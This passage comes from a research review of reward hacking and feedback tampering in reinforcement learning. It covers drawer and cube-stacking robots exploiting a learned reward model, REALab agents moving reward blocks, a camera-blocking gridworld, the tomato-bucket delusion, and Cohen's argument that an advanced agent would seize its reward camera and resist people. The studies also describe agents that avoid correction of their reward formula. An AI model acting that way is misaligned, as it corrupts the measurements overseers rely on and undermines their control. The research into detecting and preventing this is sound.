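| 0.25 | 43% | 29% | 28% |
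| 0.1 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 23% | 0% |

Wrong-object failures become more common until the average score rises to theirs, 0.55. By then few other failures remain for them to replace, and successes begin to replace wrong-object failures. If wrong-object failures scored highest, they would eventually replace the successes instead. Luo and colleagues observed this in a more restricted experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

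The main drawer runs limited the size of each update instead of imposing this exact penalty, so the formula only approximates them. Luo and colleagues tested it by reweighting the initial policy's 512 attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, compared with 10.0 and 10.2 in the eight Robometer runs. Because they made the prediction after training and set $\beta$ from the observed rise in score, it is a weaker test than a prediction made beforehand. Reweighting also cannot account for behavior that the initial policy never produced.

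### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues did make forecasts for a second task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby was almost the same red. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations, half of which stacked the bright red cube and half the decoy.

Before training the policy further, they swapped the two cubes to see what it responded to. In one scene, 74% of the cubes it stacked came from the first position before the swap and 78% after it. In another scene, the figures were 17% and 23%. The policy chose mainly by position and hardly distinguished the cubes. A decoy stack therefore mostly took the place of a target stack, so the relevant comparison was between Robometer's scores for the two. Those scores also depended on position.

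| Cube stacked | Mean score from the first position | Mean score from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

With the target in the first position, stacking the target scored 0.55 and stacking the decoy scored 0.67, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make decoy stacks more common. Over three runs, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. Training with a ground-truth reward instead eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, stacking the target scored 0.73 and stacking the decoy scored 0.52. The researchers predicted no increase in decoy stacks, which fell from 18% of attempts to zero.

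They propose making the comparison before training, by labeling and scoring some of the initial policy's attempts and rejecting the reward model if a failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It needs at most 512 labeled attempts, about a tenth of the number in a single training run.

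But whoever runs the check has to know which attempts can replace which. In the second arrangement of the cubes, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the average attempt scored 0.34. If Luo and colleagues had compared decoy stacks with all attempts, as they did for the drawers, they would have wrongly predicted an increase. They avoided this mistake because they had already found that the policy chose by position.

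### Putting the other objects back

To remove the reward for moving the wrong object, Luo and colleagues changed the pictures that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they restored the saved state for each of the eight frames, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting place, and re-rendered the picture. The robot and the named object stayed where they were. Robometer then scored the new pictures with the original instruction.

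This also tests which visible change raised the reward. With the other drawers back in place, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Most of the score for opening the wrong drawer therefore came from the visible movement of the other drawers, not from the arm's pose or anything else in the picture. For the near-red decoy in the second position, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.01.

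Training on the new scores eliminated decoy stacks in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the ground-truth reward. On the real arm, the policies trained on the new scores opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

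To check whether rendering the pictures a second time changed the scores by itself, Luo and colleagues also trained policies on pictures they had rendered again without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures increased on both tasks, so the improvement came from returning the objects to their places. They also tested a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimeter. This rule failed on the drawers. The initial policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with the rule reduced successes to 25 of 512.

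The method needs a simulator and a list of the objects that should stay put, but no labels for individual attempts. It would be unsuitable for tasks where the robot must first move an obstacle out of the way, because the pictures would show the obstacle back in place.

### What the stacking policy responded to

The rendered pictures show what was rewarded, but not what the policy had learned to respond to. Another stacking experiment helps distinguish the two. Luo and colleagues kept the target in the first position but trained with both the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer gave stacks with the blue decoy very low scores, including 0.17 when the decoy came from the second position. With the near-red decoy, taking the cube from the second position still scored higher.

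A policy that adjusted its choice to each decoy could have earned more by stacking the near-red decoy and avoiding the blue one. A policy that chose the same position for both would do better overall by always using the first position. Luo and colleagues predicted the second behavior, and the policy stopped stacking decoys of either color. In the near-red episodes, training had moved the policy away from the higher-scoring choice. This is hard to explain if the policy was adjusting to each episode to score better, but we would expect it if the policy mainly chose a position.

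In the arrangement where decoy stacks rose to 69%, the researchers wanted the bright red cube on the block, but training selected for Robometer's score, and the policy probably responded to a position on the table. The extra decoy stacks don't show that the policy had learned to seek the decoy or a high score.

The ground-truth runs raise the same question, because when the target always occupied one position, a policy could have learned to succeed every time by going there without telling the cubes apart. Luo and colleagues tested each trained policy with the cubes arranged as they had been in its training. It would have been more informative to swap the cubes after training and test the policies with learning switched off. A Robometer policy that had learned to go to the second position would then stack the correct cube, while one that had learned to pick out the decoy would go to the decoy's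 new position.

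## Test environments in which an agent can corrupt its own feedback

In the drawer experiments, the robot could change its score only by changing the scene in front of the camera. It could not reach the network that computed the score or the memory that stored it. Researchers, mostly at DeepMind, have built simulated environments in which an agent can interfere with the equipment that carries its feedback.

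### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent's actions cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) replaces this channel with objects that the agent can push, carry and throw. The paper's 3D simulator, also named REALab, stores feedback in registers. A typical register is a pair of blocks whose distance apart along one axis encodes a number. At every step, the program supplying the feedback moves one of them, the offset block, to encode the latest value. The agent then learns from whatever distance the simulator measures a moment later.

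Suppose the other block, the base, starts at position 0, and the agent earns a reward of 1. The program puts the offset block at position 1, so the reading is 1. If the agent carries the offset block to position 30, the reading rises to 30 but is correct again when the program next places the block. If the agent instead carries the base to position −30, every later reading is 30 too high, because the program still places the offset block relative to the base's original position.

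The formal model behind REALab extends the corruption function that Everitt and colleagues used for the robot in the shower. At step $t$ the agent takes an action in state $S_t$ and may also send a query $K_t$, such as an action it wants judged. The feedback function $\delta$ produces the true feedback, but the agent receives only a possibly altered version:

$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

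The corruption function $c$ depends on the state after the action, so an action can alter the feedback about itself. In REALab, $c$ follows from the physics of the blocks and isn't written by hand. For example, moving the base to −30 makes $c$ add 30 to every value. Kumar and colleagues assume that the feedback is accurate when the program supplies it. This assumption excludes cases like the flipped Lego brick, where the formula itself was wrong.

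The model also has a separate true reward, $r(S_t, A_t)$, where $A_t$ is the action. The experimenters evaluate the agent by the sum of these rewards, the true return, which the agent never receives. They can therefore compare the actual outcome with the measured one.

### Three learners in the same room

In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small ones first.

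Kumar and colleagues describe three agents that learned this task from different feedback. One received the change in its score at each step as an ordinary reward. It ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. Another learned by imitation, with the blocks encoding the action that an already competent policy would take. It gathered apples and left the blocks alone, but earned somewhat lower returns than the policy it imitated.

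The remaining agent learned from value advice, an estimate of how much total reward would follow from an action. It mostly gathered apples, but it picked up and carried blocks when it came right up to them. Training rewarded this agent only for each action's immediate effect on the advice it received, so it earned nothing extra for walking across the room to reach a block. An agent trained on the sum of future rewards gets credit for the walk as well.

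The numbers come from a companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which counts an episode as tampering if the true and received feedback ever differed by more than 10. Its "approval" agents correspond to the value-advice learner. The table also includes the paper's proposed remedy, decoupled approval, in versions based on two standard learning algorithms.

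| Training in Unlock Door | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, sent through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, yet it disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them on the way to apples. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions the feedback mechanism needs. They can measure only how much corruption occurred. They recommend comparing both the corruption and the true return with those of a baseline agent.

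By that standard, clumsiness does not explain the 78% tampering rate, since sending the same reward through the blocks raised tampering by 72 percentage points and nearly eliminated the true return. The exact rate is uncertain because it varied by 20% across three training runs, compared with less than 3% for the other agents. Uesato and colleagues attribute the variation to unstable training, because returns in this setup were roughly 300 times as large as with the secure channel. An agent that was also penalized by a network trained to detect tampering still tampered in 84% of episodes.

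Tampering did not always reduce task performance much. The policy-gradient approval agent tampered three times as often as its decoupled counterpart but collected almost as many apples. In one example, an approval agent gathered apples until it came across a block, threw it, and went back to gathering apples. The imitation learners reached a true return of 14.0, but Uesato and colleagues trained those versions on demonstrations sent through a secure channel. Imitation did significantly worse when the demonstrations were sent through the blocks, and they attributed this largely to how the blocks encoded the demonstrations.

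### Asking about one action while taking another

Ordinarily, an agent learns from a score for the action it just took, so if that action corrupts the score, the corrupted score reinforces it. Under decoupled approval, the program draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and training adjusts the probability of the scored action.

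Uesato and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that has two actions. The supervisor gives the intended action an approval of 1 and the tampering action 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score is returned. With ordinary approval, the agent receives 1 for the intended action and 10 for tampering. With decoupled approval, the supervisor scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent carries out. If the agent tampers with probability $q$, the average score returned is $1 + 10q$ for the intended action and $10q$ for tampering, so the intended action scores 1 higher on average however often the agent tampers.

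The general argument assumes that corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that depends on the state $s'$ the agent ends up in but not on the question $k$. The policy-gradient version changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\alpha\,\bigl(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Because the program draws the question independently of the action, the average contribution of the corruption is

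$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] = 0.$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible questions always add up to 1, so any change in $\theta$ that raises some of them lowers others by the same total. The corruption therefore doesn't affect the average change in the policy.

In the two-action example, the policy-gradient version favored the intended action on more than 80% of steps in 95 of 100 runs. Without decoupling, none of the 100 runs did. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, needed a further correction. When the policy happens to favor tampering, the program both tampers and requests feedback on tampering more often. High scores then accumulate for tampering, even though requesting feedback on it doesn't affect the score. Uesato and colleagues counteract this by giving larger updates to actions on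 which the program rarely requests feedback. This correction raised the share of successful runs from 15% to 98%.

The guarantee fails if an action can raise the score specifically for questions about that action. For example, an assistant could persuade its user that persuasion is helpful. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, and they don't claim that it holds in REALab. The method also needs accurate approval, which in the experiments came from a network they had already trained on the true reward.

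### A box in front of the camera

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied a simpler environment, Camera Dropbox, based on a 2015 toy model by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid can push two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points toward the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box into the bottom row to block the camera's view and then push both boxes in.

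The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step, for up to 50 steps. The ideal reward, which the agent never receives, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps and the blocking plan takes 25.

| Plan (invented step counts) | Return from observed reward | Return from ideal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push one box in | 0.90 | 0.90 |
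| Block the camera, then push both boxes in | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The blocking plan earns more than the honest plan regardless of the exact step counts. It would earn 1.5 even if it took all 50 steps, and the honest plan can never earn more than 1.

The measured and actual outcomes separate here because the camera misses a real success, so the episode continues when it should have stopped. The case is unusual because the reward counts the boxes correctly and the camera never registers a false success. Either a second camera above the hole or a formula that penalized the second box would fix the fault.

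Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates the best action for every possible state by working backward from the end:

$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_t(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\bigr].$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the most reward the agent can obtain starting from state $s$ at step $t$. Repeating the update $M$ times produces a policy that accounts for rewards up to $M$ steps ahead. When $M$ covers the whole episode, this is ordinary optimization.

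Farquhar and colleagues call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. It sets $M$ to 1, so an action gets no credit for rewards that later actions earn. With only this change the agent would wander aimlessly, so an overseer also scores each action by how promising it makes the future look. For Camera Dropbox, they calculated these scores from a policy that was optimal for the ideal reward. If a box is 10 steps from the hole under that policy, a useful step leaves 9 to go and earns an approval of $1 - 0.09 = 0.91$. A step toward blocking the camera might leave 11 and earn 0.89. The agent therefore takes the useful step, even though the overseer has no rule against blocking cameras.

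With accurate approval, the MONA policy pushed in one box and left the camera alone, while policies with long horizons blocked the camera. With random noise in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with heavy noise, some horizons gave good performance without any blocking. In a variant with semi-transparent boxes, where it took up to three boxes to block the view, the agent blocked the camera only at longer horizons. A later reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reports a reward-hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% for MONA with ideal approval.

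MONA does not prevent a hack that takes only one step, and it keeps the agent from learning good plans that the overseer cannot recognize as good. Its protection also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* explains that if the overseer waits for an action's outcome and scores that, the method approaches ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Tomatoes seen from under a bucket

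*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes an older environment in which the agent can corrupt its own observations. The agent waters tomatoes in a small garden by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. When the agent stands on a square that holds a bucket, every tomato looks watered, as if the bucket were over the agent's head. A hidden performance score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

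The drying rate shows why the bucket pays better than the work. If an agent's round brings it back to each plant every 12 steps, a plant is watered on average

$$\frac{1 + 0.97 + \dots + 0.97^{11}}{12} \approx 85\%$$

of the time. Under the bucket, the apparent figure is 100%. Meanwhile, an unattended tomato has an even chance of having dried out after about 23 steps, and a 95% chance after 100 steps, the length of the longest episode.

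Leike and colleagues trained small neural networks with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. They ran each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect high reward by altering their observations but scored poorly on actual watering.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that this test may be unfair, because nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the bucket from a clever invention, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. Everitt and colleagues proved this difficulty in general form. The reply to the objection is that designers will face the difficulty anyway, because real reward functions contain mistakes. Leike and colleagues classed the bucket as a form of "reward gaming", together with loopholes in badly written reward formulas. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which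 returns to these gridworlds, instead labels it tampering with observation and reward. The newer label fits better, because the reward formula would have worked if the agent's view had been accurate.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, added a control that the original study lacked. They first trained a network in a garden without the bucket, then continued its training in the full version, with ten random seeds. The network started using the bucket when it learned from the apparent number of watered tomatoes, but not when it learned from the true number with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights.

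Opryshko and colleagues also tested a safeguard. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the network, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. With this safeguard, the agent watered about as well as one trained on the true number. However, for the tomato task they scored the copies with a model of the garden that the bucket did not distort, so the safeguard used information missing from the agent's observations.

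### Computed optima and trained networks

The main Camera Dropbox result comes from value iteration, which takes the rules and the observed reward as given and calculates the plan with the highest return. Since blocking earns at least 1.5 and honesty at most 1, a long-horizon calculation has to produce blocking, as anyone could work out on paper. The result confirms that the reward favors tampering, as do analyses that use causal diagrams. But the policy is a computed table of best actions, so it is no evidence of what a learning agent would do or which quantity a trained network would come to track.

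A trained network may never reach the computed optimum. In REALab, when the blocks stood too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to discover that moving the blocks changed the reward, so Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance to make tampering occur. Moving the blocks would still have yielded far more reward than gathering apples, but training could not strengthen behavior that the agents had hardly tried. The 78% in Unlock Door therefore depends partly on the layout and is a poor guide to how often agents would tamper elsewhere.

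This objection doesn't apply to the comparisons that used networks trained by trial and error. In Unlock Door, similar networks tampered in 78% of episodes when the reward passed through the blocks and 6% when it did not. The tomato experiment also compared two versions of the reward, and its comparison is cleaner because the networks started from the same weights. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox, using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Over ten trials of each method, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera and MONA learned to push in a single box.

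Another experiment started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. In three trials, the network unlearned this habit in about as many steps as MONA had needed to learn the intended behavior from scratch. MONA's feedback can therefore replace the habit in an agent that already has it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

These experiments show that the feedback determined which behavior training strengthened. They leave open what the trained networks were responding to, because none of them tested the policy with learning switched off after a change to the feedback mechanism. In Camera Dropbox, the camera and the hole were always in the same places, so a network that had learned to push a box into the bottom row would block the view just as well as one whose behavior depended on the camera's line of sight.

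The tomato garden would suit such a test because the policy receives the altered observations. An experimenter could train an agent until it stays under the bucket, switch learning off, and then make the bucket transparent, so that the agent can see dry tomatoes from underneath. A policy that tracked how many tomatoes looked watered should then leave and start watering, provided it still knew how, whereas one that had only learned to go to that square would stay there.

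REALab allows a similar test of the reward signal because its agent observes the readings from the blocks, whereas the Lego arm's policy never received its reward as an input. An experimenter could switch off learning and reverse the encoding, so that carrying a block in the usual direction lowered the reading. A policy that tracked the reading should then start carrying the block the other way, while one that had only learned a routine for handling blocks would continue as before and its reward would fall.

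## Arguments about which quantity the behavior tracked

One agent in REALab carried the feedback blocks around and ignored the apples, as we would expect of an agent that pursues its reward. Several researchers have worked out in detail how such an agent would behave. Others reply that reward only strengthens whatever behavior came before it, so a policy can earn a lot of reward without representing reward at all. Both arguments are sound within limits, but neither is enough to determine what the simulated hand or Sims's swimmers were tracking.

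### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device that sits between an agent and the rest of its world. At each step the agent's action has two parts. One part acts on the world, which produces an observation $o^e_t$. The other part is a small program $d_t$, which the device runs on that observation before passing the result to the agent:

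$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

Ring and Orseau describe a device called the delusion box, which initially passes an agent's observations through unchanged. They ask which kinds of agent would reprogram it.

Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers can derive its behavior from its objective by proof or argument, without training. The first variant is a reinforcement learning agent, whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. It programs the box to replace that reward with 1.

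It does so even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to having a box, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects to average without using one. Using the box is worth at least $p$, and not using it is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work needs to be about 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure.

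Two other variants also use the box, although neither has a reward signal. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, so it programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as reaching the goal. The other tries to predict its observations, so it makes the box produce predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

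An agent's use of the box is not enough to show that it was pursuing reward. The program it sent to the box would be more informative, because the reinforcement learning agent needs to change only its reward and can still observe the world, while the goal-seeker and the predictor have to overwrite their observations and can then no longer see the world.

Ring and Orseau also give a case in which two objectives produce exactly the same behavior. They let the world rewrite the agent's code, and in a simplified version the only replacement is a program that always makes the box output zero. An optimal reinforcement learning agent receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original code survives. In that world, it acts identically to an agent whose sole objective is to preserve its code.

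In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers that these agents are drawn to the box only because their objectives are defined over their observations. An agent could instead value states of the world as its own model represents them. It would then predict that reprogramming the box would change only what it sees, and it would gain nothing by doing so. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself in the head. If this is right, skill at maximizing doesn't by itself lead an agent to deceive its own sensors.

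### Causal diagrams of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams to work out when tampering could raise an agent's reward. Squares stand for the agent's actions, circles for features of the world, and diamonds for rewards. Arrows between them mark causal influence. Interfering with something can be a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from an action, through that thing, to a reward. For the input to the reward function, the path is

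$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

Here $A_1$ is an action, and $R_2$ is a later reward computed from the observation $O_2$. The term $\Theta^O_2$ describes how the observation depends on the task-relevant features of the world. Holding a picture in front of a camera changes this dependence, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it.

In their example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area on a grid. It sees only four squares at a time and is rewarded for each diamond it sees in the goal area. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves. The plan with the highest reward is to cover all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area.

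Covering the lens usually blocks the agent's own view too, because the agent shares the camera with the reward function. Everitt and colleagues note that this doesn't happen when the two have separate sensors. The robots rewarded by Robometer had separate sensors, since a third camera filmed their attempts and the policy never received its images.

A different path, $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$, runs through the reward function itself. Tampering here means changing the formula, not the picture it receives. In a version of the grid, the formula wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds until the agent walks past a user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the value of rocks and of diamonds between −1 and +1. Three designs act differently:

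| Design (optimal agent) | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Judges plans by its present formula and foresees that a new formula would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Judges plans by its present formula and ignores that effect | Leaves the tiles alone, lets the user correct the formula, and gathers diamonds |

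If the formula could not change, all three would gather rocks. An agent that pursues the reward number behaves differently from one that pursues what its present formula rewards only if the formula can be changed. Both could still put a false picture in front of the camera if the formula scores pictures.

Everitt and colleagues note that an arrow in their diagrams means only that one thing can affect another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Their analysis also assumes that the agent optimizes its reward, and doesn't cover cases where training produces a network with some other objective. A path from action to reward therefore shows what training could strengthen. Sims's creatures had such a path, because twitching raised their scores through the faulty integrator, and evolution could select for twitching without any creature planning it.

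### A number on a box

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would work out that its reward comes from the reading, and would then pursue the reading at the expense of the outcome. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter wrote it up in an article that The Decoder reprinted.

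They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program recognizes the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, which removes the problem of how to measure a good world. But two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. The argument rests on five assumptions:

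1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so tests its hypotheses when the answer is worth more than the test.
3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test them cheaply.
5. It can gain lasting control over the camera, even against people who try to stop it.

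The first four assumptions concern which hypothesis the agent ends up with. Cohen and Hutter need the fifth to conclude that such an agent would endanger humanity by spending every available resource on protecting its camera.

To test the hypotheses, the agent can hold a piece of paper between the box and the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.3 and the paper has 0.9 written on it. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.3, and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9 because its reward physically arrives through the camera.

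Bayes' rule shows why a single trial with the paper can outweigh years of ordinary experience. After rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{box}\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)}{P(\text{camera}\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)} = \frac{P(\text{box})}{P(\text{camera})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(r_i\mid \text{box})}{P(r_i\mid \text{camera})}.$$

While nothing blocks the view, both hypotheses predict each reward equally well, so every factor in the product is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the agent initially considers the box hypothesis 1,000 times as likely as the camera hypothesis. It assigns a 0.1% chance to a glitch producing the 0.9 if the box hypothesis is true, and a 99% chance to seeing 0.9 if the camera hypothesis is true. One trial with the paper brings the odds to about even. A second trial, with an independent chance of a glitch, makes the camera hypothesis about 980 times as likely as the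 box hypothesis.

The paper still does not separate the number the camera saw from the reward the agent recorded. The camera saw 0.9, and the recognition program output the same number, which traveled down a wire and entered the agent's memory as reward. Cohen acknowledges the hypotheses that the behavior tracked one of these later quantities, but sets them aside to keep the example simple. To separate the camera's reading from the reward number, the agent would have to alter the signal somewhere after the camera.

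Cohen also discusses where the assumptions fail. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that scores the game, so the program would have no reason to test the more complex one. An agent also shouldn't run a test if it assigns one hypothesis a billion times the probability of the other and optimizes only for its next five rewards. Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates the second assumption.

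One interviewer suggests that the designers could put a sheet of paper in front of the camera themselves a few times during training. Cohen replies that they would need a way to tell the agent that those rewards are wrong, such as pressing a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly more complex camera hypothesis, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to entertain, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether that works.

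The argument also has a more basic limit. It assumes an agent that chooses its actions to maximize reward and works out what that agent would come to believe, but it doesn't show that training produces such an agent. Cohen grants that a policy could do well on some narrow tasks without reasoning about what it needs to accomplish. Sims's swimmers fit that description, and as far as anyone knows, so does the simulated hand.

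### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner expects that common training methods will mostly not produce the kind of agent Cohen describes, because of how reward enters the training. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines such an agent, a reward optimizer, as one that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

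Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The training program then makes the robot more likely to do what it just did in similar situations. If the part of the network that produced this behavior had to do with trash, the update strengthens that part and doesn't insert a thought about the button. A later version of the robot might understand that pressing the button changes its own network, but that understanding alone would give it no reason to press the button.

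The arithmetic of a simple policy-gradient update makes the point concrete. Suppose a policy decides whether to make a certain movement, based on three inputs that are each 0 or 1. They indicate whether the movement will achieve the actual outcome ($x_o$), whether it will produce a good reading ($x_m$), and whether a familiar cue is in view ($x_c$). The policy makes the movement with probability

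$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_o x_o + w_m x_m + w_c x_c)}}.$$

After the agent makes the movement and earns a reward $R$, training changes each weight by $\alpha R\,(1-\pi)\,x_j$. The reward multiplies the change but is not one of the agent's inputs.

Suppose the weights start at 0, and $\alpha$ and $R$ are 1. In an ordinary episode all three inputs are 1, so each weight rises to 0.50. Repeating the episode would raise the weights further but keep them equal. If the next episode is instead an exploit, with a good reading and the familiar cue but no real success, the weights for the reading and the cue rise to 0.77 and the weight for the outcome stays at 0.50. The reading now has more weight than the outcome, but it has the same weight as the cue because those two inputs were equal in both episodes.

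Turner uses the same reasoning to argue against the claim that selecting for reward must produce reward optimizers. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for earning reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things.

Turner limits the essay's argument to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the world, and agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, so Ring and Orseau's results don't contradict it. The argument also doesn't cover programs that plan by searching for high predicted reward. Q-learning, one of the methods used in REALab, is an in-between case. A Q-learning agent estimates the future reward of every action and takes the action with the highest estimate. But when learning stops, the estimates become a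 fixed function of the agent's inputs, so changing the reward no longer changes the agent's choices unless the change shows up in those inputs.

Paul Christiano, who had helped describe the grasping hand in 2017, objects in a comment on Turner's essay. He argues that in a system that understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will outperform trying to complete the task, so training should come to favor the reward-seeking policy. In his view, incomplete exploration would preserve the task as a goal only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which it rarely does. Lukas Finnveden adds that rare and extreme mismatches, such as seizing control of the reward, might never come up in training, but small ones come up all the time. For example, an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering what will please the rater.

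Turner says that a trained agent won't pursue reward, while Steve Byrnes defends the weaker claim that it won't necessarily do so. Early in training, task and reward go together, and an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both. If it comes to want the task and is clever enough to see that certain experiences would change what it wants, it may avoid them. Other features of training, such as a bias toward simple networks, can also outweigh a small advantage in reward.

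Exploits strengthen Christiano's objection in one respect, because a policy devoted to the task would have earned less in each episode where an exploit was rewarded. But Christiano compares pursuing reward only with pursuing the task, and a policy that has only learned to stop the hand in front of the ball scores as well as one that works out how to earn approval. Pursuing reward would have a greater advantage if the agent met many different exploits and learning a separate routine for each became cumbersome. As far as OpenAI reported, the policy controlling the hand dealt with one camera and one ball, so it had little need for anything more general than a routine.

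In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than before. One reason is that language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. This reason does not apply to networks that learned only from joint angles or images of a simulated room.

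### What an exploited episode rules out

Much like the agent in front of the magic box, a researcher who watches a trained policy has several hypotheses that fit the ordinary record equally well. Only an episode in which those hypotheses make different predictions can change their relative odds.

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a policy tracks the actual outcome, the reading, the reward number or no result at all because it only repeats a routine. The policy then performs an exploit, in which the reading is good, training rewards it, and the actual outcome does not occur. The researcher thinks a policy that tracked the actual outcome would do this only 5% of the time, by accident, and that each of the other three would do it 90% of the time. The probability of the first hypothesis falls from 25% to

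$$\frac{0.25\times 0.05}{0.25\times 0.05 + 3\times 0.25\times 0.90} \approx 1.8\%.$$

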